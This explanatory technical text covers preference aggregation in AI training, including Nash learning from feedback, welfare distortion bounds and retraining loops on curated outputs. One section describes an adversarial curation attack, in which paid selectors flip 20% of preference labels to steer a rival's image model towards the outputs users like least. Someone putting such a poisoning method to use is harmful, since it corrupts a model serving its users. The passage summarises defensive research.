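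A preference model has an advantage over a reward model when developers train in several rounds. With enough data and flexibility, its prediction for two answers doesn't depend on which other answers annotators saw, so adding a careless answer to the comparisons can't move B ahead of A the way it did with Borda scores. Munos and colleagues add that the developer can keep the preference model and extend it as the policy changes, whereas a reward model has to be relearned. They also note that near a three-way tie, a tiny change in the population can switch reward training from one answer to another, while the equilibrium moves only slightly.

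In practice the method includes a KL penalty of strength $\tau$ on both players:

$$P_\tau(\pi \succ \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

This game always has exactly one equilibrium. The simplest way to look for it is self-play. The current model writes two answers, the preference model estimates how likely the first is to win, and the developer uses that probability as a reward. When preferences form a cycle, self-play can fail to settle. If the model mostly gives A, training favours C, which beats A, then B, which beats C, and then A again. The average over all rounds may approach the equilibrium even though the latest model doesn't, but storing and averaging many large models takes a lot of memory and computation.

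Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, instead makes the model play against a blend of itself and the reference policy. With learning rate $\alpha$, each step is

$$\tilde\pi_t \propto \pi_t^{\,1-\alpha\tau}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\alpha\tau}, \qquad \pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \tilde\pi_t(y)\,\exp\!\big(\alpha\,P(y \succ \tilde\pi_t)\big).$$

The latest policy itself provably approaches the equilibrium, and its KL divergence from the equilibrium after $T$ steps is at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$ if the learning rate falls on a set schedule. With the reported value of $\tau$, 0.008, the bound is $125{,}000/(T+1)$, which guarantees little within a realistic number of steps. The proof also assumes that each answer's probability can be set directly, which isn't possible in a neural network.

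### Why the equilibrium attains the bound

The proof of the welfare guarantee uses only the shape of the sigmoid. Between 0 and $\eta$, the curve lies below its tangent at zero, which has slope $L = 1/4$, and above the straight line joining its endpoints, which has slope $\ell = (\sigma(\eta)-1/2)/\eta$. Averaging over people gives, for any two policies,

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \eta\,\big(L\,W(\pi) - \ell\,W(\pi')\big).$$

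Let $\pi$ be the equilibrium policy and $\pi'$ the policy with the highest welfare. The equilibrium policy never loses on average to any opponent, so the left side is at least zero. It follows that

$$\frac{W(\pi')}{W(\pi)} \le \frac{L}{\ell} = D(\eta),$$

the smallest distortion that any rule can guarantee from one comparison per person. The argument compares the chosen policy directly with the best one, so it loses the factor only once.

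Gölz and colleagues show that the guarantee also holds with a KL penalty, for any reference policy and any way of choosing pairs, as long as every pair has some chance of being compared. The guarantee then measures the equilibrium against every policy that is no further from the reference than the equilibrium is. In the example with x, y and z, the competition between policies compares x directly with y, so the model learns that most people prefer x.

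These are worst cases, so they don't show that Nash learning gives higher welfare on any particular dataset. When one answer is everyone's favourite, both methods may choose it and lose no welfare.

### Experiments

Munos and colleagues compared their method with ordinary RLHF on summarising online posts, using the language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The result depended heavily on the opponent that the model faced during training:

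| Opponent during training | How often the judge preferred the result to the RLHF model |
|---|---|
| The current model (self-play) | 48.9% |
| A blend with 12.5% weight on the starting model | 59.8% |
| A blend with 75% weight on the starting model | 28.4% |
| The starting model alone | 14.8% |

Almost any trained model beats the starting model, so beating it provides little guidance, which may explain the poor results in the last two rows. The 59.8% is the best of six blends, and Munos and colleagues say that the experiment was not meant to show that either method is superior. The methods relied on different learned models of preference, whose quality may differ. Because a single language model was the judge, the test also measures the quality of the summaries more than how well either method handles disagreement between people.

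Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured welfare more directly by using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees as utilities. They simulated one comparison per person for training and tested the resulting lotteries on held-out ratings. They calculated distortion separately for six overlapping groups, such as people of a certain age or people who work from home. In the group that fared worst, Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28, while an untrained lottery that gave each coffee equal probability did better, at 1.12. Training on the whole population's comparisons raised average welfare but lowered it for several groups.

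The equal lottery looked good partly because all four coffees had supporters. In a second test, a language model simulated people with different backgrounds and rated six explanations of why the sky is blue, including two that were factually wrong. The worst group's distortion was 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.74 for the equal lottery. Neither test included reward-based training, so they don't show whether lotteries lose less than ordinary RLHF in practice.

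### When a lottery stops mixing

Liu and colleagues prove that, without a penalty and with no tied votes, Nash learning mixes answers if and only if there is no Condorcet winner, and that any such mix includes at least three answers. They present this mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences, but if people are divided 51–49 between two answers, the larger side gets its favourite every time.

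A KL penalty softens this only for close votes. If the reference policy gives two answers equally often and $\tau$ is 0.008, a 51–49 split leads the trained policy to give the more popular answer 78% of the time. With a 60–40 split, it almost never gives the less popular answer.

Close votes also make the lottery sensitive to near-duplicates. Adding an exact copy of an answer does no harm, because the two share the original's probability. But Halpern and colleagues warn that a near-copy can change the lottery, however close it is to the original. For example, suppose 51% of people prefer A to B, so the model always gives A. The developer then adds A′, a slight rewording of A. Suppose 49% of people rank the answers A′ > A > B, another 49% rank them B > A′ > A, and the remaining 2%, who find all three nearly equal, rank them A > B > A′. A beats B by 2 points, B beats A′ by 2 points, and A′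 beats A by 96 points. The maximal lottery then gives B 96% of the time and each version of A 2% of the time. The effect is smaller if people can hardly tell the two wordings apart and choose between them at random.

A minority that loses one vote may also lose all the others. Without limits on what the policy can represent, Nash learning solves a separate game for each prompt, so a group that loses on care homes gets no compensation on schools or divorce. The distortion bound doesn't prevent this, because it concerns only the population's average welfare. If the same 60% of people are the majority on every prompt, and everyone values their favourite answer at 1 and the alternative at 0, always choosing the majority's answer has a distortion of 1, the best possible, even though the other 40% never get the answer they prefer.

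Brodkey and colleagues therefore use an algorithm that keeps one lottery for each group and gives each user a blend of the lotteries for the groups they belong to. With enough comparisons, it achieves the bound $D(\eta)$ within every group at once, and it approaches a distortion of 1 in any group whose members share a favourite that the KL limit allows. In the coffee test, it reduced the worst group's distortion to 1.08. The developer has to choose the groups in advance and know which ones each user belongs to, both in training and when the model answers.

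## What happens when a model is retrained on outputs chosen by one reward?

Developers often train models in rounds, with each new model learning from selected outputs of the previous one. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) lists several such methods for language models, including RFT and ReST. This loop can also arise without anyone planning it. The image generator Midjourney offers four images for each prompt, and users enlarge the one they like. A public dataset, JourneyDB, collects the enlarged images, and later models may train on them. Repeated selection can have extreme effects even when there is only one reward and therefore no disagreement to settle.

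### The update in one round

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses the single-reward version of the selection procedure introduced earlier. The current model $p_t$ generates $K$ outputs, and a selector picks output $y_k$ with probability $e^{r(y_k)}/\sum_j e^{r(y_j)}$. For $K=2$, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

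If the next model fits its training data perfectly, its distribution $p_{t+1}$ is that of the selected outputs. An output $y$ can appear in any of the $K$ positions, so

$$p_{t+1}(y) = p_t(y)\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{K e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)}+\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}e^{r(y_k)}}\right],$$

where the other $K-1$ outputs come from $p_t$. The factor after $p_t(y)$ is always below $K$, so when the selector chooses between two outputs, no output can more than double its share in one round.

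In a large pool, the average of $e^r$ is close to its average under the model, which gives the earlier update with only one reward:

$$p_{t+1}(y) = \frac{p_t(y)\,e^{r(y)}}{Z_t}, \qquad Z_t=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_t}\big[e^{r(y)}\big].$$

Falahati and colleagues prove that the error in this approximation shrinks at least as fast as $\sqrt{\log K/K}$ for outputs with nearly the highest reward.

Each round multiplies an output's probability by $e^{r(y)}$ and renormalises, so after $t$ rounds

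$$p_t(y) \propto p_0(y)\,e^{t\,r(y)}.$$

After $t$ rounds of selection, the model is the best policy for KL-penalised training that starts from $p_0$, with $\beta = 1/t$. Each further round weakens the implied penalty, and ten rounds are equivalent to ordinary preference training with a penalty of 0.1. The developer needs only the selected outputs and never computes a penalty.

A different selection rule gives the same policy without large pools. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) notes that if the developer accepts each output with probability $e^{(r(y)-r_{\max})/\beta}$, the accepted outputs follow the KL-penalised optimum exactly. But when $\beta$ is small, the developer has to reject almost every output.

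### Why variety disappears

Suppose that on the care-home prompt the selector values B and C equally, each one unit more than A. The starting model answers A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%.

| Round | A | B | C | Variance of the reward | A if the selector sees only two answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.24 | 60% |
| 1 | 36% | 48% | 16% | 0.23 | 49% |
| 2 | 17% | 62% | 21% | 0.14 | 37% |
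| 3 | 7% | 70% | 23% | 0.06 | 27% |
| 5 | 1% | 74% | 25% | 0.01 | 11% |

Selection can raise the reward only if outputs differ in reward. With large pools,

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[e^r] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{2r}]}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^r]} = \mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^r] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}(e^r)}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^r]}.$$

For finite pools, Ferbach and colleagues prove that each round of retraining raises the average of $e^r$ by at least $\frac{K-1}{K}\,\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}(e^r)/e^{r_*}$, where $r_*$ is the highest reward the starting model can reach. Since this average cannot exceed $e^{r_*}$, the increases have a finite total, so the variance of $e^r$ must shrink to zero.

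Strictly, this result concerns $e^r$, though they describe it as being about expected reward. With large pools, a similar result holds for the reward itself. If we let $t$ vary continuously in the formula for $p_t$, the average reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of the reward. *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (2021) gives a biological version, which links the speed at which a population's make-up changes to the variance in fitness. It revises a theorem that Ronald Fisher stated in 1930.

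In the limit, only the outputs with the highest reward remain, in their original proportions, so here B makes up 75% of answers and C makes up 25%. Ferbach and colleagues prove this for any pool size, as long as the starting model gives the top outputs some probability. The limit doesn't depend on how much better the top outputs are. If B and C were only 0.1 units better than A, A would still disappear, but it would take 50 rounds instead of five to reach the last row of the table.

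The split between B and C depends on the exact update rule and on the two rewards being equal. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) discusses the replicator equation, the continuous-time version of the large-pool update. That equation preserves the ratios between top-reward options, but ordinary gradient training on softmax probabilities does not. If a small error made C's reward 0.01 higher, C would eventually take over completely, but it would need 110 rounds just to draw level with B. A developer who stopped after five rounds would hardly notice the difference.

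### Image experiments

Ferbach and colleagues ran the loop on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. They first rewarded images according to the probability a classifier assigned to the airplane class. Over ten rounds of training only on selected images, the model collapsed to airplanes, as the theory predicts.

They then rewarded the classifier's confidence, regardless of which class it assigned. This reward favours no class by design, but the classifier is more confident about some classes than others, and the class proportions became increasingly unequal. Meanwhile, precision, a measure of how realistic individual images are, increased. This is the more worrying result, because a developer who checked only the quality of individual outputs would miss the change in proportions. A reward for clear writing could similarly make a model write less about subjects that are hard to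 explain clearly.

Human selectors can also introduce such a bias. Simulacra Aesthetic Captions is a set of rated images whose raters, according to its documentation, were mostly from Western, educated and rich populations. A reward model trained on those ratings helped select the images in LAION-Aesthetics, a much larger dataset.

### Mixing in reference data

Developers can limit collapse by adding fixed reference data, such as human-made examples or outputs of the starting model, in every round. If reference data makes up a share $\alpha$ of the training set, the large-pool update becomes

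$$p_{t+1}(y) = \alpha\,p_{\text{ref}}(y) + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{p_t(y)\,e^{r(y)}}{Z_t}.$$

Every output now keeps at least $\alpha$ times its reference probability. If the starting model supplies the reference data in the care-home example, A settles at 40% of answers when $\alpha$ is 0.5 and at 9% when $\alpha$ is 0.1. Of that 9%, six percentage points come directly from the reference data and three come from A answers that survive selection.

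*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) points out that, without selection, a model that fits its data exactly copies the training mixture, so repeatedly mixing in reference data brings it back to the reference distribution. With selection, the model settles between the reference distribution and the outputs that the reward favours. When Ferbach and colleagues used two-thirds real images and one-third selected ones, the classes stayed roughly equal, while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

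### Raters who differ by noise

Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, extend the loop to raters who share a reward but apply it with random variation. The rating of output $y$ becomes $r(y)+\varepsilon(y)$, with separate noise for each candidate in the pool. With large pools, the update uses

$$Q(y) = e^{r(y)}\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\varepsilon(y)}\big]$$

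in place of $e^{r(y)}$. If the noise has the same distribution for every output, it cancels out and the loop has the same limit as before.

If the amount of noise varies between outputs, selection favours those that people disagree about. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation $s$, $\log Q(y) = r(y)+s^2/2$. An answer with an average reward of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5 therefore has a $\log Q$ of 1.125, and it drives out an answer that everyone values at 1. This happens because the contested answer sometimes gets a very high rating, and exponentiating gives high ratings extra weight.

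Zhao and colleagues analyse four regimes:

| Pool | No reference data | With a share $\alpha$ of reference data |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | Only top-reward outputs remain, and tiny changes in reward can replace them all | If $\alpha > 1-1/K$, the model converges to a single limit that small changes in reward barely move |
| Infinite | The same | The limit has an explicit formula, and any positive $\alpha$ is enough if the reference data includes top-reward outputs |

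The results for finite pools assume that the noise has the same distribution for every output, and those for infinite pools with reference data need further technical conditions.

The threshold $1-1/K$ comes from comparing two versions of the model. Let $d$ be the share of probability that must be moved to turn one version's distribution into the other's. If we draw $K$ outputs from each, we can match the draws so that the two pools differ with probability at most $Kd$. The distributions of selected outputs then differ by at most $Kd$, and adding the same reference data to both reduces this bound to $(1-\alpha)Kd$. If $\alpha > 1-1/K$, then $(1-\alpha)K < 1$, so the two versions move closer in every round and must converge to the same limit.

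For pools of four, as on Midjourney, this requires more than 75% reference data. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, and Zhao and colleagues leave open what happens below the threshold. The threshold is probably much too strict, since it rises towards 100% as pools grow, while infinite pools may need hardly any reference data. In the care-home example with pools of two, the theorem requires more than 50%, but the loop converges for every positive $\alpha$.

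This kind of noise covers only part of what people mean by disagreement. Each candidate gets its own noise, so the model includes no group of raters who consistently prefer recommendations to open-ended answers. Raters with lasting differences have different rewards, and the retraining loop can behave differently in that case.

### Malicious selectors

Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a company that pays people to make bad selections on a rival's platform. A share $\phi$ of selections follows a malicious reward $\tilde r$, and the rest follows the users' reward $r$. With large pools, one round changes the average of $e^r$ by

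$$(1-\phi)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(e^r)}{\mathbb{E}[e^r]} + \phi\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(e^r,e^{\tilde r})}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\tilde r}]}.$$

If the two rewards are positively correlated, the model still improves for its users. A negative correlation can reverse the improvement only if the second term outweighs the first. In the care-home example, suppose the malicious selectors value A one unit above B and C. A still disappears if they make fewer than 27% of the selections.

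Wei and Zhang's attack on an image model was much more effective. They assumed that users preferred the CIFAR-10 classes in a fixed order, with airplanes first, and flipped the preference labels on 20% of image pairs. When an algorithm chose the pairs to make the covariance as negative as possible, the model ended up producing mostly the classes that users liked least. Random flips did less damage, and their effects varied widely between runs. For the targeted attack, the rival must know what users want, which it could learn from its own customers.

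Adding real images moved the class proportions back towards those in the real data but not towards what users preferred. Filtering out unusual selections risks removing the honest preferences of minorities.

### What the models idealise

The main results assume that each new model has unlimited capacity and exactly reproduces the distribution of selected outputs. Real networks share parameters between outputs and learn from finite samples. An answer with a probability of 0.1% has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000. A model that exactly fitted a sample without that answer would never give it again unless reference data restored it. Chance alone could therefore eliminate B or C, even though their 75–25 split never changes in the theory. The image experiments used ordinary networks, which suggests that collapse itself does not depend on perfect fitting.

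Most of these analyses also keep the reward fixed, although people's tastes may change with what they see. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lets preferences drift towards the model's typical output. Without reference data, any output with a large enough initial advantage can come to dominate, because its popularity strengthens the taste for it. In the paper's experiment, users who initially preferred airplanes raised the share of airplanes in the model's output from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds, and users who preferred cats shifted the model's output towards cats.

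This is weak evidence that changing tastes matter, because a fixed preference for airplanes had already produced the same collapse in Ferbach and colleagues' experiment. When reference data made up 90% of each training set, the classes stayed close to equal from either starting preference. But the theorem guaranteeing a single outcome doesn't cover this test, because with the experiment's settings, the theorem's condition allows only about one selected output per ten billion training examples. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their constants are worst-case values.

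They also show that a developer can choose the reference data to protect particular classes. Four such classes each kept a share of at least 8% with 33% reference data weighted towards them, but none of the four did with 50% reference data spread evenly over all ten classes.

Finally, the basic loop contains only one model, but models on the open web learn from each other's outputs. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, prove that in this setting, adding human-selected data to one model's training can make it serve its own users worse in the long run. The extra selection changes what a second model learns, and training on the second model's outputs can move the first away from what its users want.

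## What happens when two parties select the training data in turn?

Falahati and colleagues model a developer and the public taking turns selecting outputs, each by its own reward, and call this the alignment game. The question is which outputs survive if the two keep selecting indefinitely.

### The developer–public loop

Each round has four steps:

1. The developer draws a pool of outputs and selects from it by the developer's reward, $r_D$, using the same Bradley–Terry rule as in the single-reward loop.
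2. The developer trains the next model on the selected outputs.
3. The public selects from the new model's outputs by its own reward, $r_P$, for example by upvoting and sharing.
4. The public's picks join the dataset, which also keeps everything from earlier rounds.

Like the main analyses of the single-reward loop, this one assumes that rewards are fixed and that the model fits the training data perfectly. It also assumes that synthetic data eventually far outnumber the original data. The claimed results depend on each party's favourites, the outputs it rewards most highly.

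| Favourites | Outputs that survive |
|---|---|
| The same for both parties | The shared favourites |
| Partly overlapping | Only the shared favourites |
| No overlap | Those of the developer's favourites that the public likes best |

In each case the survivors keep their original proportions, and the probability of everything else shrinks exponentially. Falahati and colleagues call the first case a consensus trap, since full agreement leaves the least variety. They attribute the developer's priority in the last case to a first-mover advantage.

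The three rows amount to one rule. The developer's favourites form a shortlist, and the public's favourites on that shortlist survive. Social choice theorists call this serial dictatorship. In the care-home example, let the developer have the larger group's utilities from the earlier table and the public the smaller group's:

| Answer | Developer's reward | Public's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
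| A: recommends the move | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B: considerations only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C: tentative recommendation | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |

The developer's shortlist contains only A, so the model ends up always giving A. It would do so even if both parties valued C at 0.99.

Falahati and colleagues also prove that neither party can gain by misreporting its reward, whatever the other reports. This follows from the claimed limits, under which the process acts as a serial dictatorship. An honest developer always gets a favourite, which it can't improve on, and an honest public gets the best of what the developer leaves.

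### Does it matter who selects first?

Suppose that the developer's pool consists entirely of outputs that the public picked in the previous round. With large pools, each selection multiplies an output's probability by the exponential of its reward and then rescales. One selection by each party multiplies it by $e^{r_D}e^{r_P}$, so after $t$ rounds

$$p_t(y) \propto p_0(y)\,\exp\!\big(t\,[\,r_D(y)+r_P(y)\,]\big).$$

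Successive selections therefore add the two rewards, and the order makes no difference. The model concentrates on the outputs with the highest total.

If the parties share any favourites, those have the highest total, which agrees with the first two rows of the claimed results. If they share none, the output with the highest total may be neither party's favourite. On the care-home prompt, that output is C. When all outputs start with equal shares, C makes up 58% of answers after 10 rounds and 99% after 50.

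The developer gains no advantage here by selecting first, but either party would gain influence by selecting more consistently. If the public's rewards were twice as large, meaning that it more reliably picked the answers it prefers, the totals would be 1 for A, 2 for B and 1.65 for C, and B would take over.

The developer has priority in the paper because the equation for the new model contains only the developer's factor. The public's picks enter the dataset from which the developer draws the next pool, but Falahati and colleagues assume that this pool has roughly the same distribution as the model's own outputs, which removes the effect of the public's selection. The process then reduces to the single-reward loop of Ferbach and colleagues, in which all the developer's favourites survive whether or not the public likes them. As written, the equations therefore give the public even less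 influence than the claimed results do. The limit for parties with no shared favourites does not follow from these equations or from the version in which the rewards add.

Real pipelines probably lie between the two versions. Suppose some of the developer's pool comes from the public's picks and the rest is unselected model output. On the care-home prompt, A takes over if the public's picks make up less than about 78% of the pool, and C takes over if they make up more than about 86%. Between those figures, both answers survive. So the developer can have an advantage, because all the training data pass through its selection and only some pass through the public's.

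Keeping old data slows the model's movement towards the highest total reward but doesn't stop it. If each round adds the same number of public picks to a dataset that never discards anything, the newest picks make up an ever smaller part of it, so progress is no longer exponential. Once C dominates, halving A's remaining share takes more than a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed.

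The order can matter when pools are small, because the effect of a selection then depends on what else is in the pool. In one example, each pool holds two items, each party selects only from the other's latest picks, and the starting mix is 90% A and 10% C. A eventually wins if the developer goes first, and C wins if the public does. This first-mover advantage appears only when A's starting share is between about 88.5% and 90.7%.

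### Coverage, equal influence and the starting point

The main theorem in Falahati and colleagues concerns parties whose favourites differ. It holds that no recursive mechanism based on Bradley–Terry selection can have all three of these properties:

- **Full coverage.** Outputs that only the developer ranks top and outputs that only the public ranks top both keep some probability for ever.
- **Symmetric influence.** Swapping the two parties' rewards leaves the long-run distribution unchanged.
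- **Independence of the starting point.** Any two starting models that give every output some probability lead to the same long-run distribution.

They conclude that designers have to accept homogenisation, unequal power or historical lock-in.

When rewards add, a short proof gives a stronger result. The ratio between two outputs' probabilities after $t$ rounds is their starting ratio times $e^{t\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in total reward. Both can survive only if $\Delta$ is zero, and then their ratio never changes. If C didn't exist, A and B would tie at a total of 1, and a model that started with 70% A would still give A 70% of the time after a million rounds. Full coverage therefore rules out independence of the starting point by itself. Accepting unequal power wouldn't help, because the same argument applies when one party's reward has a larger weight.

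But the theorem's wording is too broad. In the later model of Falahati and colleagues, a random draw decides whose reward applies to each selected sample. If the draw is even and only A and B are available, the model settles at 50–50 from any starting mixture, which meets all three conditions.

A companion theorem states that no mechanism of the kind the paper calls "asymmetric sequential" can give a result that is the same whoever goes first, Pareto optimal, and unique for each pair of rewards. Yet when the rewards are added, C has all three properties on the care-home prompt. It wins in either order and from any starting model that includes it, and no mixture of answers is better for one party without being worse for the other. The theorem avoids this counterexample if "asymmetric" means that the order affects the result, but that definition already rules out a result that is the same whoever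 goes first.

After the change, parties can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the developer claims to value A at 1.2 instead of 1, A's total rises above C's. The model then gives A, and the developer's true utility rises from 0.55 to 1. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) similarly concludes that when fine-tuning maximises the groups' total welfare without payments, groups have an incentive to misreport under most circumstances. For instance, a group might pretend to care less for an output so that the model produces others it likes more. In the retraining loop, a party can get the same kind of advantage without filing a false report, by selecting more strictly than its real preferences warrant.

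### Two experiments

Falahati and colleagues first tested the loop on points in a plane. Each party gave a reward of 1 to points inside its own circle of radius 1 and penalized points outside it more the farther away they were. The dataset began with 1,000 points spread evenly over a large square. In each of 100 rounds, the developer selected 100 points, a simple statistical model trained on them generated 200 new ones, and the public picked 50 of the new points to add to the dataset.

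The points gathered inside the shared circle when the circles coincided, and in the overlap when the circles overlapped. Both ways of modelling the loop predict the first result, but only the claimed limits and the summed rewards predict the second.

Only the test with separate circles could distinguish those two. The circles have centres at (0, 0) and (3, 0), and the claimed limit is (1, 0), the point of the developer's circle nearest the public's. The total reward is equally high at that point and at its mirror image, (2, 0), on the edge of the public's circle, and lower everywhere else. Falahati and colleagues report that the points settled on the developer's side, and that the developer stayed much more satisfied than the public.

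This favours developer priority but doesn't show that selecting first caused it. The developer kept 100 points from a dataset that grew from 1,000 to 6,000, while the public kept 50 out of 200. Unless the same point could be picked repeatedly, the developer's selection was far stricter, and stricter selection would favour the developer whichever party selected first.

The second experiment used GPT-2, with rewards for the number of words in a response. The developer selected 1,000 of 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia articles, the model trained on them and wrote 2,000 responses, and the public selected half of those. The paper gives two inconsistent descriptions of the lengths that each party preferred:

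| Case | Ranges in the main text | Ranges in the figure caption | Reported average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 4 words for both | 4 words for both | 4 words |
| Overlapping | Developer 2–4, public 4–6 | Developer 1–3, public 3–5 | Around 3–4 words |
| No overlap | Developer 1–3, public 5–6 | Developer 3–4, public 5–6 | About 4 words |

The discrepancy matters most in the last row. If the caption is right, four words is the length in the developer's range that comes closest to what the public wants, as the theorem predicts. If the main text is right, four words lies outside both ranges, a compromise that contradicts the theorem. An average also can't distinguish a model that always writes four words from one that writes three half the time and five otherwise. The experiment shows that the loop can push a language model towards a length that both parties accept, but it doesn't show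 which party prevails when they want different things.

### Switching rewards between rounds

A developer might hope to preserve variety by letting the parties take turns, with one reward governing all of the selection in some rounds and the other reward governing the rest. If $r_1$ governs $n_1$ rounds and $r_2$ governs $n_2$, large pools give

$$p(y) \propto p_0(y)\,\exp\!\big(n_1 r_1(y) + n_2 r_2(y)\big).$$

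The outcome depends only on how many rounds use each reward. In the long run, the model concentrates on the response with the highest weighted sum of rewards, where each reward's weight is its share of the rounds, so taking turns does not preserve variety by itself. On the care-home prompt, the model converges on A if the developer's reward is used in more than 55% of rounds, on B if it is used in less than 45%, and on C in between.

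Even an exact tie is easily broken. Suppose that only A and B are available and a coin toss picks the reward for each round. The ratio of A to B is the starting ratio times $e^{n_1-n_2}$, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the number of rounds each reward was picked. After 100 rounds, the typical gap between $n_1$ and $n_2$ is about 10, so if the answers started out equally common, one would be roughly 22,000 times as common as the other. With training samples of a few thousand outputs, the model would probably lose the rarer answer permanently. Strict alternation avoids these swings, but a slight change in either reward still breaks the tie.

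Population genetics has the same result for organisms in a changing environment. *How does plant chemodiversity evolve?* uses the rule that, when generations don't overlap, a gene variant's long-term fate depends on its geometric mean fitness, not on the order or length of the good and bad periods. If we treat $e^{r}$ as fitness, the logarithm of the geometric mean is the average reward.

The condition about generations matters because variety can survive when part of a population escapes selection. *Partial protection from fluctuating selection* describes how a refuge such as a seed bank gives rare types an advantage, although selection must be strong to keep several genes variable this way. In retraining, old data can serve as the seed bank. Suppose the two rewards alternate, but each round replaces only half of the dataset. While B is rare, a round that favours A multiplies B's share by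 0.68 and a round that favours B multiplies it by 1.86, so B's share grows by about 27% every two rounds. The same holds for A when A is rare, so neither disappears. The less data each round replaces, the more closely taking turns resembles letting both rewards select within the same round.

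## What happens when several rewards select data within each retraining round?

If every round uses both parties' rewards, each to pick part of the training data, both parties' favourite outputs can survive indefinitely without any old or human-made data. Falahati and colleagues call this procedure pluralistic curation. In an earlier workshop paper, *Embrace the Diversity*, they called it polarized curation. As in the earlier example of mixing selected data, a random draw picks the reward for each training sample, $r_1$ with probability $q$ and $r_2$ otherwise. With large pools, each round multiplies an output's probability by

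$$W_t(y) = q\,\frac{e^{r_1(y)}}{Z_1} + (1-q)\,\frac{e^{r_2(y)}}{Z_2}, \qquad Z_i = \mathbb{E}_{p_t}\big[e^{r_i}\big].$$

Selecting data with both rewards in each round adds the two exponentials, each divided by its own average, whereas taking turns multiplies them over time. Dividing by the average helps whichever party the current model serves badly. If outputs that score well on $r_1$ are rare, the average $Z_1$ is small, so the probability of those outputs grows quickly.

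On the care-home prompt, suppose A gets a reward of 5 from $r_1$ and 0 from $r_2$, B gets 0 from $r_1$ and 5 from $r_2$, and $q$ is one half. A model that initially gives A 99% of the time gives it 70% of the time after one round and 50.6% after two.

### Near-optimal regions and leakage

Real outputs come in many versions, so Falahati and colleagues group them into near-optimal regions. Region $i$ contains every output whose reward $r_i$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the highest possible. Their analysis makes three main assumptions:

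- The regions do not overlap, and the starting model gives each some probability.
- In every round, $W_t(y)$ is at most some constant $\rho < 1$ for every output outside both regions.
- Outputs in one region score well below the maximum on the other reward, by at least $\Delta_1-\varepsilon$ for $r_1$ and $\Delta_2-\varepsilon$ for $r_2$.

The probability outside the two regions then shrinks at least as fast as $\rho^t$. How the rest divides depends on leakage, which occurs when one party's reward selects the other party's favourites. The leakage factors are

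$$\kappa_i = e^{-(\Delta_i - 2\varepsilon)}.$$

Let $a$ be the long-run share of region 1. When $r_1$ does the selecting, region 1 supplies at least $a/(a+\kappa_1(1-a))$ of the selected samples. Since $r_1$ selects a fraction $q$ of all samples, a stable share must satisfy

$$a \;\ge\; q\,\frac{a}{a+\kappa_1(1-a)}.$$

Rearranging this, and repeating the argument for region 2, gives

$$\frac{q-\kappa_1}{1-\kappa_1} \;\le\; a \;\le\; \frac{q}{1-\kappa_2}.$$

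If $q$ lies between $\kappa_1$ and $1-\kappa_2$, neither region can disappear. As the gaps grow, both bounds approach $q$. With A and B as above, the bounds are 49.7% and 50.3%. With a 60–40 draw and gaps of only 1, they are 37% and 95%.

An exact answer is available when all outputs in a region have the same pair of rewards:

$$a = q + \frac{q\,\kappa_2}{1-\kappa_2} - \frac{(1-q)\,\kappa_1}{1-\kappa_1},$$

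limited to the range from 0 to 1. The upper bound ignores leakage from $r_1$, and the lower bound ignores leakage from $r_2$. When the two leakage factors are equal, leakage exaggerates the larger party's share. The 60–40 draw with gaps of 1 gives the larger party 72% of the outputs, and a party with a weight of 27% or less would lose its favourite altogether. A simulation by Falahati and colleagues shows the same pattern on a smaller scale, with a weight of 0.9 producing a share of 91.0%.

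Within a region of equally rewarded outputs, the outputs always keep their original proportions relative to one another. With more than two rewards, each region's share also approaches, as leakage goes to zero, the probability of drawing that region's reward.

### The Nash bargaining theorem

Falahati and colleagues interpret the limiting mixture as a weighted Nash bargaining solution. Their theorem starts with two fixed distributions, $P_1$ over region 1 and $P_2$ over region 2, and considers only mixtures of the form

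$$p_\alpha = \alpha P_1 + (1-\alpha)P_2.$$

Each party's utility is its average reward. Its disagreement value is what it would get if the model always used the other party's distribution. Let $g_1$ be how much party 1 gains when the model switches from $P_2$ to $P_1$, and let $g_2$ be how much party 2 gains from the opposite switch. Both must be positive. Averages are linear, so under $p_\alpha$ the parties gain $\alpha g_1$ and $(1-\alpha)g_2$, and the weighted Nash product is

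$$(\alpha g_1)^q\big((1-\alpha)g_2\big)^{1-q} = g_1^{\,q}\,g_2^{\,1-q}\;\alpha^q(1-\alpha)^{1-q}.$$

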